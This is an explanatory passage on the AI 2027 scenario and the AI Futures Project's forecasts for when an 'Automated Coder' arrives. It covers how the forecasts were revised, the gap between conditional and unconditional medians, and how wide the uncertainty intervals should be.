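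Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team wanted it to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. He said its timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Any story that detailed is unlikely to come true in full. A story with 20 independent steps, each 90% likely, would have a 12% chance. The scenario is therefore more useful for working out what would follow from one company's lead than for predicting a date.

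The AI Futures Project's later forecasts give probabilities for dates instead of a story. One of their main milestones is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August 2026 the project reported that its timelines had shortened slightly again and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

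These forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out most of the decisions that *AI 2027* is about. This sensibly separates a technical question from a political one, but it means that the median of mid-2028 is not a prediction of what will happen. Suppose there is a 30% chance that regulation, pauses or a lack of money delays the milestone by two years. The probability of reaching it by mid-2028 is then 0.7 × 50%, or 35%, because a delayed milestone would have had to be technically possible by mid-2026, and it wasn't. The unconditional median is therefore later than mid-2028, though how much later depends on the rest of the distribution.

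The size of the revisions also suggests how wide the intervals should be. Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about three months, with no pause or new law to explain it. A 90% interval only two years wide would therefore be hard to defend, even for the technical question alone. The AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty should shrink on average as data come in, but could easily grow. If progress is slower than expected, the remaining probability spreads over more years, and the supply of compute and researchers grows more slowly in those later years.
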